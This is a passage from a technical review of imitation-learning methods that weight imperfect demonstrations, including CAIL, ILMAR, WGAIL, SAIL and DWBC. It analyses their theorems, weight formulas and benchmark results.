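$$\nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta^{\text{new}})\cdot\nabla L_{\text{inner}}(\theta)\;\ge\;C\,\|\nabla L_{\text{inner}}(\theta)\|^2,$$

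where C is a constant, and the model's step size must be at most 2C/L.

The theorem depends mainly on the alignment assumption. If the two gradients already agree, following one will reduce both losses, but the weights are supposed to bring them into agreement. The proof skips any model step that violates the assumption, so the theorem would hold even for a run that skipped every step and learned nothing. The three updates don't include this check.

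The second theorem bounds the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights. It adds the assumptions that the gradients are bounded and that the outer loss after a model step is smooth in the weights. Over T iterations, with κ proportional to 1/√T and μ proportional to 1/T, the smallest squared gradient is at most a constant times 1/√T. Zhang and colleagues describe this as convergence to the optimal confidence.

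A vanishing gradient shows only that the outer loss is locally flat, which could occur at a local minimum or a saddle point even when better weights exist elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that their conclusion requires the outer loss to be convex in the weights, which would make every flat point a global minimum. However, a ranking loss computed through a neural network is generally not convex.

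The theorem's step sizes cause a more basic problem. The gradient with respect to each weight is proportional to μ, as the derivation above shows. Since the theorem sets μ proportional to 1/T, the gradient shrinks in longer runs whatever the weights are. Over all T iterations, the weights move by at most a constant times 1/√T in total, so in a long run they would barely leave their starting values. The theorem therefore provides almost no evidence about whether CAIL finds good weights, and the case for CAIL rests on the experiments.

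*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves a stronger result in a simpler setting. It studies language models trained on people's choices between two answers, some of which are mislabelled. The theorem assumes that the model can fit each comparison separately and that the outer loss has a single minimum. If the trusted comparisons are clean, the best weights then recover the clean solution. For example, suppose people really prefer answer A 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1, but the noisy labels favour it only 70% of the time, or 7 to 3. Giving labels for A about 3.9 times the weight of labels for B restores the odds to 9 to 1. The theorem doesn't show that gradient steps on a real network will find those weights.

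### Four tasks and their p-values

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on two simulated MuJoCo tasks and two robot arms. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target, and in Ant, a four-legged body runs forward. For these tasks, five policies ranging from worse than random to near-optimal each produced an equal share of the 200 trajectories. A simulated Panda arm and a real UR5e arm had to carry a bottle past an obstacle to a platform. The demonstrations for the arms were hand-crafted and varied continuously from near-optimal to failed. On every task, CAIL received a ranking of 5% of the trajectories, or ten of the 200.

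The baselines included unweighted AIRL, 2IWIL rebuilt on AIRL, and T-REX, which learns a reward from the rankings and trains a policy on it. The table gives average returns and, in brackets, the baseline used for each reported p-value.

| Task | CAIL | 2IWIL | Unweighted AIRL | Best policy | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −7.8 | −23.1 | −25.9 | −4.3 | 0.0000054 (T-REX) |
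| Ant | 3,826 | 3,474 | 3,016 | 4,787 | 0.14 (2IWIL) |
| Panda arm, simulated | −62.9 | −120.6 | −237.0 | −35.4 | 0.097 (2IWIL) |
| UR5e arm, real | −34.3 | −52.4 | −597.8 | −31.1 | 0.021 (AIRL) |

CAIL had the best average on all four tasks. According to the abstract, it "significantly outperforms" other methods, but the difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 on only two of the tasks. In a further test on Ant, with the optimal demonstrations removed, CAIL did significantly better than 2IWIL (p = 0.0067). So CAIL probably helps, but the evidence is weak on Ant with the full mixture and on the Panda arm.

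Zhang and colleagues call T-REX the closest baseline on Reacher and AIRL the closest on the UR5e, although 2IWIL's average return was closer to CAIL's on both. This doesn't make CAIL look better than it should, because a one-sided test against 2IWIL gives a p-value below 0.001 on both tasks. That test uses the published means and standard deviations, with ten runs per method, and the same calculation reproduces all four p-values in the table.

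A few failures can dominate the average return on the robot arms, because dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle carries a 2,000-point penalty. CAIL completed all 100 trials on both arms. 2IWIL also succeeded often but took longer detours.

The number of ranked trajectories made surprisingly little difference to CAIL. On Reacher, it scored −8.0 with two ranked trajectories, which give one comparison, and −7.8 with all 200 ranked, while T-REX improved from −83.7 to −27.2. One comparison is very little information for setting 10,000 weights, and Zhang and colleagues report no run with a shuffled ranking, which would show how much the order matters. Sensitivity tests on Ant raise a similar doubt, because performance was stable for values of κ from 0.001 to 100 even though each weight's change is proportional to κ. However, CAIL did give higher weights on average to demonstrations from better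 policies, as it should.

### Why evenly spaced scores failed

2IWIL needs confidence scores, so Zhang and colleagues converted the rankings into evenly spaced scores, from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best. They consider this reasonable when nothing else is known, but also blame it for 2IWIL's poor results, because adjacent trajectories in a ranking can be nearly equal or far apart in quality.

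Even spacing can produce large errors in the confidences. Suppose the ten ranked trajectories include two from each of the five policies. If the optimal policy's behaviour is easy to recognise, the correct confidences are about 1 for its two trajectories and 0 for the other eight. Even spacing instead gives 1, 0.89, 0.78 and so on down to 0, so the two optimal trajectories have only 38% of the total weight. That is more than the 20% they would have without weighting, but far less than the 100% they should have.

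This error comes from converting rankings into confidence scores, so more rankings can't correct it. On Reacher, 2IWIL scored −23.3 with 5% of the trajectories ranked and −25.2 with all of them ranked. The comparison between CAIL and 2IWIL shows that CAIL makes better use of rankings, but it doesn't show how 2IWIL would perform with the confidence scores it was designed for.

Rankings can also produce weights without a second level of optimisation. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, first fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of trajectory segments. They then choose the weights that maximise the average of this reward plus a bonus for spreading the weight widely. The solution is a simple formula:

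$$w(\text{trajectory})\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{learned return of the trajectory}}{\text{temperature}}\right).$$

With learned returns of 3, 2 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the three trajectories get 71%, 26% and 4% of the weight. At a temperature of 2, they get 55%, 33% and 12%. Cao and colleagues prove a bound that shows the trade-off in choosing the temperature. A lower temperature removes more of the bad trajectories if the highest learned return belongs to a good one, but it also exaggerates small and possibly meaningless differences among the good trajectories.

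Their method, PAIL, uses the learned reward to choose what to imitate rather than to train the policy directly, because a reward fitted to few comparisons may generalise badly. PAIL also adds promising trajectories from the learner's own practice to the pool, which lets it outperform the original demonstrations. Cao and colleagues report a 73.2% average improvement over their baselines on simulated locomotion with few preferences. That figure combines the effects of weighting and adding new trajectories.

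### Ranking actions offline

CAIL's imitator has to practise in the environment, which can be slow or dangerous on a real robot. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts the bilevel idea to behavioral cloning, which needs no practice. Its method, ILMAR, uses one expert trajectory alongside the mixed pool and needs no human rankings.

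A neural network takes a state and two actions and estimates the probability that the first action is better. It is trained on comparisons that assume expert actions are better than the current policy's, and everyone's actions are better than random ones. The network then compares each demonstrated action with the one the current policy would take. If the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better is above 0.5, that probability becomes the action's weight. Otherwise the weight is 0.

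These weights depend on whether an action improves on the learner's, regardless of whether it came from an expert. Mediocre demonstrations can therefore be useful early in training and stop counting once the policy outperforms them. The weakness is that the training comparisons never directly pair a mediocre demonstrator's action with the learner's, so the network has to infer which is better from the other comparisons.

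ILMAR's outer loss is the cloning loss on the expert trajectory after a weighted update to the policy. As in CAIL, a sample should gain weight if its gradient agrees with the outer gradient. But ILMAR changes the parameters of the ranking network instead of adjusting each weight separately, so correcting the weight of one action also affects the weights of similar actions. ILMAR also continues to train the ranking network on its ordinary loss, using two coefficients to balance it against the outer loss.

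Fan and colleagues tested ILMAR on four MuJoCo tasks. The pool contained 400 expert trajectories and 100, 400 or 1,600 worse ones. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, plain cloning already scored 98.4 with 100 worse trajectories, so there was little room for improvement. With 1,600 worse trajectories, the average scores were as follows.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ILMAR | 93.2 |
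| ILMAR, ranking loss only | 87.8 |
| Best baseline | 77.3 |
| Plain cloning | 71.0 |
| ILMAR, outer loss only | 58.6 |

The best baseline method weights demonstrations by how closely they resemble the expert data. Most of ILMAR's advantage comes from the ranking network, which beats that baseline without any outer loss. The outer loss adds about five points, most of them on Hopper, a one-legged jumping task where results without it varied widely between seeds. The outer loss alone does worse than no weighting. Fan and colleagues suggest that training can get stuck because the outer loss assigns weights tentatively and without prior knowledge.

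ILMAR's margin partly reflects tuning. Fan and colleagues searched for the best pair of coefficients on each task in this hardest mixture, but left the baselines at their published settings. The search used the policies' true returns, which an offline user wouldn't have. With five expert trajectories and both coefficients fixed at 1, ILMAR scored 90.9 and the same baseline scored 84.9, a lead of 6 points instead of 16. The tuned version scored above 90.9 with only one expert trajectory.

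The outer loss seems useful as a supplement to other methods. In the test with five expert trajectories, adding it raised the best baseline's score from 84.9 to 90.0 and a second method's from 69.6 to 75.5. ILMAR's weights also tracked the true rewards closely, with rank correlations of 0.79 on Ant and 0.72 on Humanoid (1 means the rankings are identical).

### What the outer loss should measure

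A bilevel method can only be as good as its outer loss, and a cloning loss is a questionable guide to task performance. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained a robot to move chess pieces. With 100 demonstrations, the cloning loss on held-out data reached its minimum after about 2,000 updates, then more than doubled while the success rate rose from zero to 10%. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out loss would have selected one that never succeeded. This result concerns model selection rather than weighting, but weights tuned to the same loss could go wrong for the same reason.

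Even a good outer loss stops being informative once the model satisfies it. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse nearly the same three updates for classification, with a small clean dataset supplying the outer loss. They prove that training goes through three phases in very wide networks:

- At first, correctly labelled examples rise to a weight of 1 and mislabelled ones fall to 0.
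- The weights then stay there while the model learns to fit the clean data.
- Once it fits them well, the outer gradient becomes smaller than the approximation errors, and mislabelled examples can regain weight.

The proof assumes that examples of the same class update the network in similar directions and examples of different classes update it in opposite ones. It also keeps the product of the two step sizes fixed, whereas CAIL's second theorem lets that product shrink to zero. CAIL's ranking loss would stop changing the weights even more abruptly, because its gradient is exactly zero once every ranked pair is correctly ordered by a margin larger than the tiny smoothing width. Further adversarial training could disturb the order, and the ranking loss would then change the weights again.

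Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, greatly reduce the number of weights by giving one to each group of demonstrations. For each group, they use trial steps to find the weights that let a policy fit that group as well as possible, and record the resulting loss as the group's target. A second stage then raises the weight of groups whose current loss is furthest above their target. In a simulated picking task with 60 optimal and 30 suboptimal demonstrations, the optimal group made up 67% of the data and received 94% of the weight. The weighting method significantly affected success in picking, but not in a second task, opening a drawer or moving a slider (p = 0.18).

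The method didn't need labels saying which group was better, but someone had to sort the demonstrations into groups first. The targets also suggest that it was detecting predictability rather than quality. Even at its best, the policy fitted the suboptimal group less well, with a loss of 1.89 against 1.51, so that group had a higher target and was less likely to gain weight. A group of consistent but bad demonstrations might not lose weight in the same way. Parekh and colleagues themselves warn that accurate imitation doesn't always mean success, since dropping a ball into a large bin tolerates errors that would make a throw at a moving target miss.

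Influence functions offer a related approach that works on a trained policy. They estimate how giving a sample slightly more weight would change some measure of performance:

$$\text{influence of sample } i=-\nabla(\text{measure})\cdot H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is CAIL's gradient with the step size μ replaced by the inverse of H, which accounts for how the model would settle after retraining instead of after one step. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses the loss on held-out demonstrations as the measure, so the chess result is a warning here too. *CUPID* instead estimates each demonstration's influence on the return measured in actual runs and keeps the highest-ranked ones. *ATHENA* (2026) applies the same principle to π0, a large robot model that takes images and language as input, and counts each run as +1 for success or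 −1 for failure.

Measuring success directly avoids the mismatch between cloning loss and performance, but the robot has to do test runs before anyone can score the data. Computation is also a concern for methods that change the weights during training. *SARM* (2025) argues that reshaping the dataset as the policy learns takes a lot of computation and tuning, and instead gets its weights from a separately trained model of task progress. Zhang and colleagues argue that CAIL's extra gradients take little computation because each batch involves only a few thousand weights. Their runs on a single processor averaged about 21 minutes for Reacher and nearly five hours for Ant.

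## Taking weights from an adversarial imitation learner without labels

WGAIL (weighted GAIL), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs neither the confidence scores that 2IWIL needs nor the rankings that CAIL needs. It computes each weight from the discriminator and the learner's policy, both of which GAIL already trains. In the original tests, WGAIL beat GAIL almost everywhere, sometimes by a wide margin. However, its derivation treats common actions as good ones, and another group's retest found much smaller gains.

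### Imitating a better demonstrator

Like 2IWIL, WGAIL multiplies the demonstration term of GAIL's objective by a weight w, so the learner's target becomes w times the pool's occupancy measure. If we treat the pool as coming from one average demonstrator with policy π_pool, the weights replace that demonstrator with a new one.

To make the new demonstrator better, Wang and colleagues use the advantage A(s,a), which is how much more reward action a leads to than the pool policy's average in state s. They look for the policy with the highest average advantage, minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pool policy. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, so a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. The solution is

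$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{pool}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

which corresponds to weights of w = exp(A/β).

At the junction from the first section, four of ten people turned left, which was the good choice. Suppose the reward is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. The average reward is 0.4, so the advantages are +0.6 and −0.4. With β = 1, the weights are 1.82 and 0.67, and the new policy turns left 64% of the time instead of 40%.

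This new policy is at least as good as the pool policy from every state. The pool policy's average advantage is zero in each state by definition. Moving probability towards actions with higher advantage can only raise that average, so the new policy earns at least as much reward by the policy improvement theorem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues made this argument for behavioral cloning in 2018, in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*. Their data included rewards, so they could estimate the advantage directly. In a car-racing simulator, plain cloning scored 2,710 and their strongest weighting scored 9,492.

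The argument applies less directly to GAIL, which also matches how often the learner visits each state. Suppose the left and right turns lead onto roads of equal length with no further choices. Every advantage on the roads is zero, so every weight there is 1, and the weighted data still put 40% of the road traffic on the left. No policy can turn left 64% of the time and be on the left road 40% of the time, so the learner has to compromise between the two.

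### The weight formula

WGAIL has no rewards from which to estimate the advantage, so Wang and colleagues work backwards from the discriminator. An output D near 1 again means "learner". If the learner and the demonstrators visit each state equally often, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{learner}}(a\mid s)+w(s,a)\,\pi_{\text{pool}}(a\mid s)}.$$

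This has two unknowns, the weight and the pool policy. To remove one, they replace the advantage with the log-probability of the demonstrated action, A = log π_pool. Since w = exp(A/β), it follows that π_pool = exp(A) = w^β. The second term in the denominator becomes w^(β+1), and solving for w gives

$$w(s,a)=\left[\left(\frac{1}{D(s,a)}-1\right)\pi_{\text{learner}}(a\mid s)\right]^{\frac{1}{\beta+1}}.$$

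A demonstrated pair therefore gets a high weight if the discriminator rates it as very likely to have come from a demonstration and the learner would probably take the same action. When β = 1, a pair with D = 0.2 and a learner probability of 0.5 has a weight of √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.41. A pair with D = 0.8 and a learner probability of 0.05 has a weight of √(0.25 × 0.05), or about 0.11, so the first pair counts nearly 13 times as much as the second.

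### Why common actions count as good

The idea of replacing advantage with log-probability comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL. The paper shows that the two are equal for an optimal policy whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. Such a policy takes better actions more often, so an action's frequency indicates how good it is.

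A mixed pool doesn't have this property. At the junction, the log-probabilities are −0.92 for left and −0.51 for right, so the bad turn appears to have the higher advantage. With β = 1, the weights equal the probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, and the share of left turns falls from 40% to 31%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution produces a "lower-temperature version" of the pool policy, which takes common actions more often and rare ones less. But their improvement theorem applies to weights based on the true advantage, so it doesn't cover the weights that WGAIL computes.

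The learner's probability in the formula doesn't help here, because it cancels when the discriminator is perfect, leaving (1/D − 1) × π_learner equal to the current weight times π_pool. If all weights start at 1 and β = 1, the first update gives the square root of π_pool, and repeated updates approach π_pool. At the junction, the share of left turns would fall from 40% to 35%, then 33%, and eventually 31%.

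In practice, WGAIL can do better than this because the learner and the demonstrators don't visit states equally often. A real discriminator picks up that difference too, which multiplies the quantity inside the formula's brackets by

$$\frac{\text{how often demonstrators visit the state}}{\text{how often the learner visits it}}.$$

Early in training, the learner rarely reaches the states of a fast, steady run. If the demonstrators visit such a state 100 times as often as the learner, its weight rises tenfold at β = 1. The weight of bad demonstrations rises less if they look like the learner's own failures, and Wang, Du and Xu (2023) note in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that an early policy may resemble the worse demonstrations. So the mismatch between the states the demonstrators and the learner visit, which the derivation ignores, may be what separates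 good data from bad. But it would also raise the weight of bad demonstrations wherever they reach states the learner hasn't visited.

### Relying on a half-trained discriminator

The formula requires an optimal discriminator, which GAIL doesn't normally have because training has to keep the discriminator and the policy in balance. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the discriminator easily overpowers the policy early in training, and argue that it is close enough to optimal at that stage. WGAIL therefore starts with a warm-up in which every weight is 1, then alternates between updating the weights and the policy, and stops updating the weights early.

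These two precautions conflict. The warm-up is meant to bring the states that the learner and the demonstrators visit closer together, as the derivation assumes, but the discriminator overpowers the learner most easily when those states are far apart. The weights have to come from a period when both conditions roughly hold, and the theory doesn't specify when that is.

A discriminator that separates the two sources easily may also give inaccurate probabilities. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.001 both mean that a pair almost certainly came from a demonstration, yet at β = 1 the second gives the pair about 3.2 times as much weight. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested WGAIL in *Imitating the Imperfect* and argue that the assumption of a near-optimal early discriminator can fail because adversarial training is unstable.

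### Results in MuJoCo and Atari

For the MuJoCo tests, Wang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning on each of four tasks and saved three checkpoints, the last of which was optimal. The weaker demonstration mix had equal amounts of data from the first two checkpoints, and the stronger mix had equal amounts from the first and the last. They ran five random seeds and measured how far the simulated body travelled by the end of a run.

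| Task | Mix | WGAIL | GAIL | 2IWIL | Cloning | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Weaker | 111.8 | 84.5 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 177.9 |
| Ant | Stronger | 182.0 | 113.6 | 130.1 | 135.8 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah | Weaker | 120.7 | 102.2 | 101.4 | 99.2 | 195.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Stronger | 190.2 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 118.2 | 195.8 |
| Walker2d | Weaker | 5.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 24.7 |
| Walker2d | Stronger | 18.1 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
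| Hopper | Weaker | 12.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 18.6 |
| Hopper | Stronger | 14.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 18.6 |

WGAIL beat GAIL in seven of the eight settings. Its gains were largest with the stronger mix, where it roughly matched the optimal policy on Ant and HalfCheetah. The comparison with 2IWIL is less informative because, as on Pendulum, 2IWIL's confidence scores were rescaled rewards instead of probabilities.

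Using only 1/D as the weight gave 82.5 on Ant with the weaker mix, slightly below GAIL, and 155.9 with the stronger mix. The discriminator accounts for about three fifths of WGAIL's gain on the stronger mix and none of it on the weaker one.

The most encouraging test mixed equal amounts of data from all three checkpoints. On Ant, the average weights were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587 from the worst checkpoint to the best, so the optimal policy supplied a third of the data and received 80% of the weight. On HalfCheetah it received 75%. The weights cannot simply have favoured the largest source, since all three were the same size. WGAIL outperformed GAIL on all four tasks, by 172.6 to 123.0 on Ant but only 15.6 to 14.3 on Hopper.

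The Atari results were weaker. Wang and colleagues used two checkpoints on each of five games and describe the improvement over GAIL as minor on four of them. WGAIL beat GAIL by 1,835 to 1,541 on Beam Rider, −6.0 to −6.7 on Pong and 649 to 591 on Seaquest, but scored slightly lower on Hero. On Pong, 2IWIL scored 9.9 and the expert 21. The published Q*bert figures look like a misprint, because they give GAIL a negative score, which isn't possible in that game. Wang and colleagues suspect that adversarial methods have a performance limit on Atari, with or without weights.

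Pan and colleagues' retest used six demonstrators, each a different blend of an optimal policy and an early checkpoint. On average, 50% of the data was optimal in one setting and 10% in the other. The table gives average returns, with GAIL trained only on the optimal part of the 50% data as a reference.

| Task | WGAIL, 50% optimal | GAIL, 50% optimal | WGAIL, 10% optimal | GAIL, 10% optimal | GAIL, optimal part only |
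|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,744 | 1,387 | 972 | 1,440 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,336 | 3,036 | 3,976 | 3,163 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 116 | 77 | 49 | 37 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 665 | 949 | 704 | 738 | 3,703 |

The 50% optimal data resemble the stronger mix in the original tests, yet WGAIL closed only 8% of the gap between GAIL and the reference on Ant and 21% on HalfCheetah. With 10% optimal data, it beat GAIL on two tasks and trailed it on two, always by less than the larger of the two standard deviations. The retest suggests that WGAIL's large gains depend on the training setup. It doesn't refute the original numbers, because it used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and appeared in a paper promoting another method.

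### When bad demonstrations dominate

Wang and colleagues argue that WGAIL can work even when most demonstrations are bad, because good demonstrations tend to be alike, while mistakes differ from one another. They say only that even many scattered mistakes "might" fail to form a pattern that earns a high weight. This is more plausible for random slips than for bad habits, because a detour that most novices take is also a pattern.

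To test this, they varied the share of optimal data on Ant. WGAIL and GAIL both failed at 0% and 12.5%. WGAIL did better than GAIL at 25%, and by a wider margin at 50%, but had no lead when all the data were optimal. In the 2023 follow-up, three of the same researchers were more pessimistic about small shares of optimal data. WGAIL again did best at 50%, but it was about level with GAIL below 25%. The researchers warned that heavy contamination can damage the imitator's training and, through it, the weights. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, which the three also co-wrote, argues more broadly that estimating weights during training can be unstable and slow to converge.

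### SAIL's threshold on the learned reward

SAIL (selective adversarial imitation learning), which Wang and colleagues also published in 2021, has a simpler rule. It builds on Wasserstein GAIL, a variant that replaces the discriminator with a learned reward function r(s,a). Training makes the average reward of the demonstrations as much higher than the learner's as a smoothness penalty allows. (The SAIL paper abbreviates this variant to WGAIL as well, but it has no weights.) SAIL then changes the demonstration half to

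$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\bigl[w(s,a)\,(r(s,a)-K)\bigr],$$

where K is a threshold. The weights that maximise this are 1 for every pair whose reward is at least K and 0 for the rest, which is hard filtering. The soft variant uses a smooth curve instead:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{K-r(s,a)}}.$$

The two variants differ most near the threshold. With K = 2.5, rewards of 2.6 and 2.4 get hard weights of 1 and 0 but soft weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Rewards of 4 and 1 get soft weights of 0.82 and 0.18.

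SAIL's choices can reinforce themselves, because a pair with a weight of 0 no longer helps to train the reward used to exclude it. To limit early mistakes, SAIL trains without weights for about the first 10% of training. It then sets K to the median reward in the batch, which admits half of the demonstration pairs, and gradually lowers K towards the minimum. If only a quarter of the pool is good, half of the pairs admitted at the median are bad even when the reward ranks every pair perfectly.

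By the end, the hard variant admits almost everything, so the filter mainly determines what the learner copies first. Wang and colleagues compare this to self-paced learning, which starts with easy examples and adds harder ones. The soft variant still gives more weight to higher rewards. If K has fallen to 1.2, rewards of 2 and 4 both get a hard weight of 1, but their soft weights are 0.69 and 0.94.

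The tests used six checkpoints of increasing quality. The weaker mix combined the four worst, and the stronger mix combined the two worst with the two best. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

| Task | Mix | Wasserstein GAIL | SAIL, hard | SAIL, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Weaker | 1,210 | 1,655 | 1,729 |
| Ant | Stronger | 2,638 | 3,244 | 3,289 |
| HalfCheetah | Weaker | 462 | 3,924 | 4,035 |
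| HalfCheetah | Stronger | 3,437 | 4,299 | 4,415 |
| Walker2d | Weaker | 2,170 | 2,244 | 2,278 |
| Walker2d | Stronger | 2,193 | 2,717 | 3,105 |
| Swimmer | Weaker | 52 | 58 | 54 |
| Swimmer | Stronger | 44 | 48 | 51 |

Both variants beat the unweighted method in every setting, although the gains on Swimmer and on the weaker Walker2d mix were small. Soft SAIL also beat 2IWIL in six of the eight settings without using any confidence scores.

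Soft weights did better than hard ones in seven of the eight settings, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on the stronger Walker2d mix. When Wang and colleagues added SAIL to InfoGAIL, a version of GAIL that learns several styles of behaviour at once, soft weights did better in only five of the eight settings. On the stronger Swimmer mix, the soft variant scored 26 and the hard variant 45. In these tests, using weights at all mattered far more than whether they were hard or soft.

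## Weighting a mixed pool by its resemblance to a few expert demonstrations

GAIL and its weighted versions must interact with the environment during training, which is a problem wherever a half-trained policy could break a machine or hurt a patient. Discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns only from recorded data. It uses a small set of state-action pairs from an expert and a large mixed pool of pairs that nobody has to score or rank. A discriminator learns to recognise the expert's pairs, and its output determines how much each pair counts in the cloning loss.

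### Treating the pool as unlabeled

Xu and colleagues argue against the simplest approach, which is to train the discriminator to output 1 for the expert set and 0 for the pool. They say it would learn to give 0 to every step in the pool, including the good ones it is supposed to find.

This failure comes from memorising a finite dataset. With unlimited data, the best output for a pair is e/(e + p), where e and p are the pair's relative frequencies in the expert set and the pool. If a tenth of the pool is expert behaviour, a pair that only the expert produces is ten times as common in the expert set as in the pool, so the best output is 10/11, or about 0.91, whichever set the pair came from. But states usually consist of continuous numbers, so hardly any pair occurs twice, and a large enough network can memorise which set each sample came from.

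DWBC instead uses positive-unlabeled learning, with the expert set as the positives and an assumed expert share for the pool. The loss on the negatives is then whatever remains of the pool's loss after subtracting the part due to expert behaviour, and the expert set provides an estimate of that part. With d near 1 meaning "expert", the discriminator minimises

$$\text{assumed share}\times\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log d]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[-\log(1-d)]-\text{assumed share}\times\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-d)].$$

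To find the best output for one pair, write h for the assumed share. The pair contributes

$$-h\,e\log d-(p-h\,e)\log(1-d).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives h e/d = (p − h e)/(1 − d), and therefore

$$d=\text{assumed share}\times\frac{e}{p}.$$

If the assumed share is correct, this is the pair's confidence.

The new loss corrects the discriminator's target, but a network can still lower the loss without limit by memorising the samples. Kiryo and colleagues' clamp addresses this problem. DWBC has no clamp and instead clips d to between 0.1 and 0.9. Clipping limits how far the loss can fall, but memorisation still gives the lowest loss, so DWBC depends on the network giving similar pairs similar values of d.

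### Giving the discriminator the policy's opinion

DWBC's discriminator also receives the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. Xu and colleagues illustrate why with an expert set that contains only the ends of expert runs, and a pool that contains the beginnings of expert runs and various bad runs. The beginnings all look alike and none resembles the expert set, so the state and action provide little evidence of which actions are expert. A policy trained on expert actions should give a higher probability to another expert action than to a bad one, which should help the discriminator tell them apart.

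Xu and colleagues call this cooperation, because improving either the policy or the discriminator helps the other. The same loop could also reinforce a mistake. In the example, the policy learns its first actions only from the pool, and if most beginnings there are bad, it may assign the bad actions higher probability. Xu and colleagues report no run without the log-probability, so its contribution is unknown.

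The extra input also lets the trained discriminator judge a different policy from the log-probabilities that policy gives to the expert's actions. Xu and colleagues tried this with nine policies on each of three tasks, and the discriminator's average output ranked almost every pair of policies correctly. Anyone working offline could use this ranking to choose a policy without test runs.

### What the weights do

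Besides cloning the expert set, DWBC's policy gets an extra loss intended to make the discriminator's task harder, so that the discriminator becomes more robust. The exact gradient of this extra loss depends on how strongly the discriminator responds to the policy's log-probability. Xu and colleagues drop that factor because it is unknown, so the resulting weights are better understood as a heuristic:

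$$w=\frac{1}{1-d}\ \text{ in the pool},\qquad w=\text{constant}-\frac{\text{assumed share}}{d(1-d)}\ \text{ in the expert set}.$$

The policy's loss is the sum of separate averages over the two sets. Xu and colleagues set the constant to 7.5 and the assumed share to 0.5 on every dataset. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) lists the same values for its own tests with the released DWBC code. The table shows the resulting weights, with a constant of 1 for comparison.

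| Discriminator output | Pool weight | Expert weight, constant 7.5 | Expert weight, constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.94 | −4.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.94 | −4.56 |

The paper requires only that the constant be at least 1, but at 1 every expert step would have a negative weight, and training would push the policy away from the expert's actions. To keep every expert weight positive, the constant must exceed the assumed share divided by 0.09, which is 5.56 here. Raising the assumed share to 0.7 without changing the constant would produce negative weights at both ends of the range.

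DWBC's pool weights range only from 1.11 to 10, so it never drops a random step, and a perfectly recognised expert step counts at most nine times as much as a random one. Whether that is enough depends on the ratio of expert to random steps in the pool. One Hopper pool has 9,000 expert steps and about 21,700 random ones, so perfect recognition would give the expert steps 79% of the pool's weight. The corresponding HalfCheetah pool has 9,000 expert steps and a million random ones, so the expert steps would get only 7%.

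The paper doesn't mention it, but the formulas also imply that with the best possible discriminator, the amount subtracted from the expert weights exactly cancels the weight added by the pool. This holds for any state-action pair the expert sometimes visits, as long as d is within the clipping limits. If a pair is equally common in both sets, for example, d is 0.5. The pool then contributes a weight of 2 and the expert set 5.5, for a total of 7.5, which is what the expert set would contribute alone if nothing were subtracted. Within these limits, the pool supplies more samples, but the target is still to clone the expert set. The pool changes the target only where clipping takes effect. There, each clearly expert-like pool step adds a weight of as much as 10, and each clearly bad one adds 1.11.

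### When the assumed share is wrong

A wrong assumed share multiplies every confidence by the same factor:

$$d=\frac{\text{assumed share}}{\text{true share}}\times\text{confidence}.$$

The table shows the pool weights that result when the true share is 0.2.

| Correct confidence | Assumed share 0.05 | Assumed share 0.2 | Assumed share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 2 | 10 |
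| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.33 |

If the assumed share is too low, the weights are nearly equal and the policy largely clones the pool as it is. If the share is too high, doubtful steps reach the upper limit and count as much as certain ones. Overestimating the share does little harm when good and bad behaviour are easy to tell apart, because confidences near 0 stay low after multiplication. It matters much more when the pool contains many intermediate levels of skill.

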